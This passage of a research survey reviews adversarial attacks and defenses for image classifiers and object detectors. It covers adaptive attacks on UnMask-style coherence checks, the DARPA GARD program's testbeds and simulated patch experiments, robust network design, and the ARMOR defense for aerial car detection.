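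Yin and colleagues ran the closest adaptive test of a coherence check on an object detector. They attacked SCEME, which had done very well against attackers who ignored it. Their attack first changes the image until the detector gives the wrong label. It then works out which context profiles would look normal for that label and changes the image again to produce both. In most cases, it fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and got past the context check more than 80% of the time. The result does not apply directly to UnMask, which uses a fixed list of parts, whereas SCEME learns its rules from data. But UnMask also depends on a neural network to find the parts, and an attacker can optimize against that network in the same way.

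AmI, a similar defense for face recognition, strengthens the neurons linked to facial attributes and rejects an image if this changes the answer. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced its detection rate to 0%, even with attacks that weren't designed to evade it. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) partly disputes this, reporting that AmI still works against Carlini's attack with different settings but is very sensitive to them.

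There is a theoretical reason for doubt too. Detecting an attack sounds easier than labeling the attacked image correctly, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two are closely related. Suppose a detector of attacks accepts an original image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. It is then possible to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

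- Given an altered image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.
- The search always finds something, because the original is within ε/2.
- Whatever it finds is within ε of the original, so its label must be correct.

The search would take far too long to run in practice. Still, nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust by giving them extra computation of this kind, so a detector deserves suspicion if it implies a classifier much more robust than the best known. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied such a classifier. He thought this was mainly because most of the detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

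He did not examine UnMask, but the same reasoning applies to it. On the easiest class set, Freitas and colleagues report almost equally good detection at every attack strength, including the momentum attack with a limit of 16 per pixel. If that held against all attackers, it would imply that a very accurate classifier exists at a limit of 8, where adversarial training left ResNet50 with 22% accuracy on the same classes. More likely, a better attack would get past UnMask. The proof does not cover patches, because patch size is not the kind of distance it requires.

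### UnMask as one layer among several

Freitas and colleagues expected UnMask to be "one of multiple techniques used in concert", not a complete defense. It runs alongside the classifier without changing it, so a designer could add it to an adversarially trained network. Combined with other defenses, it would stop careless attackers and make the rest work harder. UnMask handled up to four images a second on one graphics processor, and more processors would make it faster.

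It is uncertain how much more work the extra layer creates for an attacker. The speech check added about 12% to the distortion an attacker needed. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defense in which three networks voted on the label, and reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. Keeping the extra layer secret may not help for long, because, as Cornelius and colleagues pointed out, there are few enough known defenses for an attacker to try them all.

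No adaptive test of UnMask itself seems to have appeared. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detection methods, describes it as an object-based approach. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that people had to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defense, which helps explain why many defenses never face one. AI agents can now write some of these attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defenses and asked them to write the attacks. Using models from early 2025, one agent broke 13% of the implementations and another broke 21%. UnMask's code and data are public, so anyone could have an agent try to attack it.

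## Simulated scenes, stronger attacks and the end of the program, 2021–2026

Unlike the UnMask experiments, GARD's own evaluations included adversarial patches, which are altered regions, such as posters, that disrupt how a model interprets the whole scene. Distance, light and the camera affect how a patch looks to a detector, and researchers in the program began using a driving simulator to study these effects.

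### The testbed

Armory, the program's testbed, is software from Two Six Technologies for running the same attack on the same defense repeatedly under fixed conditions. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and its datasets and scenarios from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. ART is an open-source library that IBM started and later gave to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. When DARPA (2021) released the tools, it said that Google Research had added defenses known to be broken, each using a common idea, so that researchers could practice finding the faults.

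The program also had a set of real photographs, APRICOT, with more than 1,000 labeled images of printed patches in everyday places. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), at Intel and MITRE, described its limits in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, a paper that credits GARD. They pointed out that APRICOT does not label every object in its images, that some of the patches fail against some models, and that taking new photographs is slow. The patches are also fixed, so APRICOT cannot show how well a defense would work against an attacker who designs a patch to beat it.

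### Patches in simulated streets

To get around these limits, Liu and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They wrote a tool that records a simulated scene through several kinds of sensor and labels every object automatically. A settings file fixes the weather, time of day, traffic and camera positions, so other researchers can recreate a scene exactly or change only one condition.

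The paper compares three ways of adding a patch:

- **Pasting:** a program copies the patch onto the finished image. A patch on a shaded sidewalk then has no shadow on it.
- **Color correction:** the simulator shows a green rectangle in the scene. A program measures how the lighting changes the green, makes a similar change to the patch, and pastes it over the rectangle.
- **Rendering:** the simulator treats the patch as a surface in the scene, with the same light, shadows and reflections as everything else.

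Liu and colleagues also showed two defenses failing when conditions changed. One assumed a still camera and removed the background of a video, along with the patch. A slight camera movement left the patch in the picture. The other searched for unusual colors and fine detail. It found the patch in a low-resolution image, like those it had been trained on, but marked the wrong areas in a high-resolution one. Attacks had the same weakness, since a patch designed from one video of a pedestrian worked less well than one designed from ten. The paper illustrates each failure with example images but gives no failure rates.

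Intel released two pieces of software from this work, OSCAR and MART. OSCAR is a repository containing the GARD defenses from Intel Labs and Georgia Tech, trained models, and tools for collecting CARLA data. Intel Labs' *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit* describes MART, which is for building attacks from interchangeable parts. A researcher can replace one part, such as the method that adjusts the pixels, without rewriting the others.

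The program's seventh evaluation also used CARLA. Its object-detection test had 20 street scenes seen from above, each with a green rectangle that the attacker could fill with any pattern. The detector was a Faster R-CNN trained to find vehicles and pedestrians, the same type of detector that ShapeShifter had attacked. DARPA's evaluators added the patches digitally instead of having CARLA render them.

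Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives reference results for similar overhead scenes in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. With no defense, the stronger of two patch attacks cut the score from 0.65 to 0.05 and raised false detections from 3.1 to 56.1 per image. A detector that also had a depth sensor scored 0.14 under a version of the attack that also altered the depth readings.

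The weaker attack cut the score to 0.43. JPEG compression, the baseline defense, worsened the results, with scores of 0.40 under attack and 0.59 without an attack. DARPA's Defense Figure of Merit measures the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers. If precision is used in place of accuracy, compression scores about −0.14. The target for the program's last phase was above 0.95.

### Better networks for adversarial training

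In 2023 members of the team returned to adversarial training to study which network designs benefit from it most. For *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel compared design choices by training more than 150 networks of roughly the same size on ImageNet. One of their 18 guidelines was that combining the best individual settings does not always give the best network.

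The main text of *RobArch* does not credit the award, but *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper with the same ImageNet results, does. It reduces the group's advice to three principles. Networks should be deeper and narrower than usual. Their first layers should process overlapping regions of the image and shrink it gradually. Their main building blocks should use smooth activation functions and a component that adjusts how much weight each feature gets.

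The group tested the redesigned networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures labeled correctly, with the attacks limited to ε = 4/255.

| Original network | Unaltered: original | Unaltered: redesigned | AutoAttack: original | AutoAttack: redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.87 | 70.17 | 34.96 | 44.14 |
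| ResNet-101 | 67.06 | 71.88 | 39.78 | 46.26 |
| WRN-101-2 | 69.30 | 73.44 | 42.00 | 48.94 |

This is stronger evidence than the UnMask results, because three of the attacks had full access to the defended network. The gains on small images were less impressive. Peng and colleagues report gains of 1 to 3 percentage points, but the individual results range from 0.2 to 3.5, and their most accurate CIFAR-10 network gained only 0.4. All the networks were classifiers, and none of the tests used patches, so the results do not show whether the same designs would help an object detector on a simulated street.

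Chau's group also worked on simulated attacks. *REVAMP* (Hull, Wang and Chau, 2023) presents a tool that alters the surface of an object in a realistic 3D scene until a model misidentifies it. Chau's authorship and the paper's subject suggest a link to the award, but the paper doesn't mention it. In the paper's example, a detector identified a mailbox as a stop sign only after heavy alteration, and then with low confidence. The paper gives no success rates.

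### Faint perturbations that survive a camera

Printers and cameras usually spoil faint perturbations and make an attack harder to design. An attacker improves an image by calculating how each pixel affects the model's error, but this calculation cannot be traced back through a printer, a camera or CARLA's renderer. REVAMP uses a renderer that allows it. ShapeShifter had dealt with printers and cameras by averaging over many simulated distortions and making large, visible changes.

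In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (November 2024), Weilin Xu and colleagues, most of them at Intel, found that faint changes could work too. They measured the model's error on a photograph of the printout, which included the distortions from the printer and camera. When working out how to improve the attack, they treated the image as if the printer and camera had not changed it. This approximation is good enough because brightening a pixel in the file generally brightens the same spot in the photograph, and the attack requires only whether to make each pixel lighter or darker, not how much the photograph will change.

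They first tested the method on six ImageNet pictures, using an office laser printer, an iPhone and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. Before any attack, the classifier labeled five of the six correctly, both on the computer and in the photographs. The table shows how many it labeled correctly under projected gradient descent.

| ε (out of 255) | Ordinary attack, on the computer | Ordinary attack, photographed | New method, photographed |
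|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Six pictures are enough to show that the attack is possible but not to measure how often it works. Even if they were a random sample of everything the classifier might see, misclassifying all six would be consistent with a true accuracy as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. The attacker also had full knowledge of the model and could print each picture again at every step and photograph it with the target's own camera, which a real attacker would rarely have.

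The classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, had no defense. The adversarially trained networks in *Robust Principles* kept 44 to 49% accuracy at the same ε of 4/255, against attacks that had not been weakened by printing. They would probably have resisted the printed pictures much better, but Xu's group did not test those networks.

For the second experiment, the group rebuilt the 20 scenes of the seventh evaluation with OSCAR's tools, because DARPA's released data lacked information that CARLA needed. They had the simulator render each patch and ran the attacks with MART. Most patches started as a painting of a city. The results are in AP50, the average precision when a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50% of their combined area. The other columns give the number of errors over all 20 scenes.

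| Patch | False detections in the background | Missed objects | AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 303 | 44.81% |
| Unaltered painting | 15 | 306 | 43.29% |
| Painting, ε = 2/255 | 44 | 342 | 33.20% |
| Painting, ε = 4/255 | 86 | 391 | 17.12% |
| Painting, ε = 8/255 | 110 | 436 | 4.22% |
| No limit on changes, without the new method | 16 | 314 | 38.73% |
| No limit on changes, with the new method | 157 | 476 | 0.00% |

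The unlimited patch made without the new method could contain any pattern, yet it did less harm than a painting whose pixels had changed by at most 2 out of 255. This is likely because the attack had fitted its pattern to a digital image, and CARLA's lighting and materials then changed the colors that reached the detector. The new method accounted for these changes at every step.

The program's own tests scored only patches added digitally. In Armory's baselines, such a patch almost destroyed the detector's performance, but in Xu's experiment, a patch made without regard to rendering barely worked once it was part of the scene. The two results can't be compared exactly because the attack settings and scores differ, but they suggest that tests with digital patches exaggerate the danger from an attacker who ignores lighting and do not measure the danger from one who allows for it. A defense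 might also do well in these tests by detecting signs of pasting that a real poster would not have, such as missing shadows.

The 20 simulated scenes contain hundreds of objects, but the group tested only one detector on them, and it missed about 300 objects even without an attack. The group tried the patches only in the simulator and left making perturbations that survive changes in the surroundings to later work. It called the perturbations imperceptible but reported no test with human viewers.

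Newer tools address some of the problems with simulation. *UNDREAM* (2025) combines photorealistic scenes with a differentiable renderer, which makes it possible to calculate how changes to an object in the scene affect a model's output. *AdvScene* (2026) reconstructs real places from photographs, because the scenes built into simulators may not match any place where a system will operate.

### The rule against new attacks

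Xu and colleagues called their attack novel and credited DARPA with part of the funding, although GARD's rules prohibited inventing new attacks. DARPA had allowed one exception in the 2019 solicitation, saying the government would negotiate changes to a team's assignment if there were too few published attacks to support the work.

Neither DARPA nor Intel seems to have explained how the paper fitted the rule. DARPA may have agreed to such a change, since few faint attacks still worked through a camera. It may also have regarded the work as an adaptation of published attacks. The approximation was already known from attacks on digital defenses, and DARPA had told the testbed team to adapt published attacks to physical conditions where necessary. Or DARPA's money may have paid for the tools and scenes but not for the attack itself.

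### The end of GARD

DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the program for that year and nothing for 2025. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency had given some of its tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department and could adapt the tools to military needs. Turek did not say which tools these were or whether any came from Intel and Georgia Tech.

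The program page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists four public resources: Armory, ART, APRICOT and Google's practice defenses. It credits them to five organizations, which do not include Intel or Georgia Tech. That omission is weak evidence about the team's later work, because the Pentagon's testing office had already published the same list and credits in DOT&E's *GARD* (2022) in May 2022, two years before the program ended. No final report from the Intel and Georgia Tech team seems to be public.

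Two Six Technologies marked the original repository for Armory, one of the shared tools, as deprecated and reserved it for GARD teams. Ecosyste.ms, an index of scientific software, lists the repository's last code change as more than two years old. HEART, an open-source library, extends ART for testing models under attack. Intel's OSCAR is still available, but the company does not accept outside contributions.

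DARPA returned to the subject with SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a program to build a team that attacks military AI systems to assess them. GARD had excluded attacks on military systems. Jason Martin, who had led Intel's side of the GARD team, moved to HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. The 2024 paper lists him at HiddenLayer, with a note that he contributed while at Intel.

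### Defenses for object detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still study defenses for classifiers more than defenses for detectors. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) compared ten earlier surveys and found only one that covered object detection. They also concluded that no single defense for classifiers handles every kind of attack, although GARD had sought defenses that worked against whole classes of threat.

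*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), one of the more promising recent defenses, comes partly from Chau's group. It aims to protect detectors that find cars in aerial images, where an attacker can hide a car by putting a printed patch on its roof. During part of the training, ARMOR blacks out everything outside the boxes around the cars. It also places patches of random pixels on the cars so that the detector learns to recognize a car with something on its roof. The coherence checks that the team proposed in 2020 relied on an object's surroundings to expose a false detection. ARMOR does almost the reverse, training the detector to depend less on the surroundings because they can mislead it.

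The main test used 63 images from one street camera and measured the detector's average confidence that each car was there. A detector normally reports an object when its confidence is at least 0.50.

| Condition | Other defenses | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.91–0.96 | 0.92 |
| Patch made without knowledge of the defense | 0.31–0.48 | 0.73 |
| Patch made for the defended detector | 0.14–0.30 | 0.62 |

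The other defenses included SHIELD, the group's JPEG-based method from 2018. If anything, the last row overstates how well SHIELD and the other add-on defenses work, because Wang and colleagues designed the patches used against them to fool only the underlying detector, whereas they attacked ARMOR directly. They also varied the attack on ARMOR, and the most effective version lowered its average confidence to 0.48, just under the usual reporting threshold.

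ARMOR also worked in a physical test. With printed patches on real car roofs, average detection confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR, 0.38 with ordinary training on the same street and 0.01 with no training on that street. The attacker in this test did not know about the defense. ARMOR did worse than ordinary training on motion-blurred images without a patch, where its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinarily trained detector.
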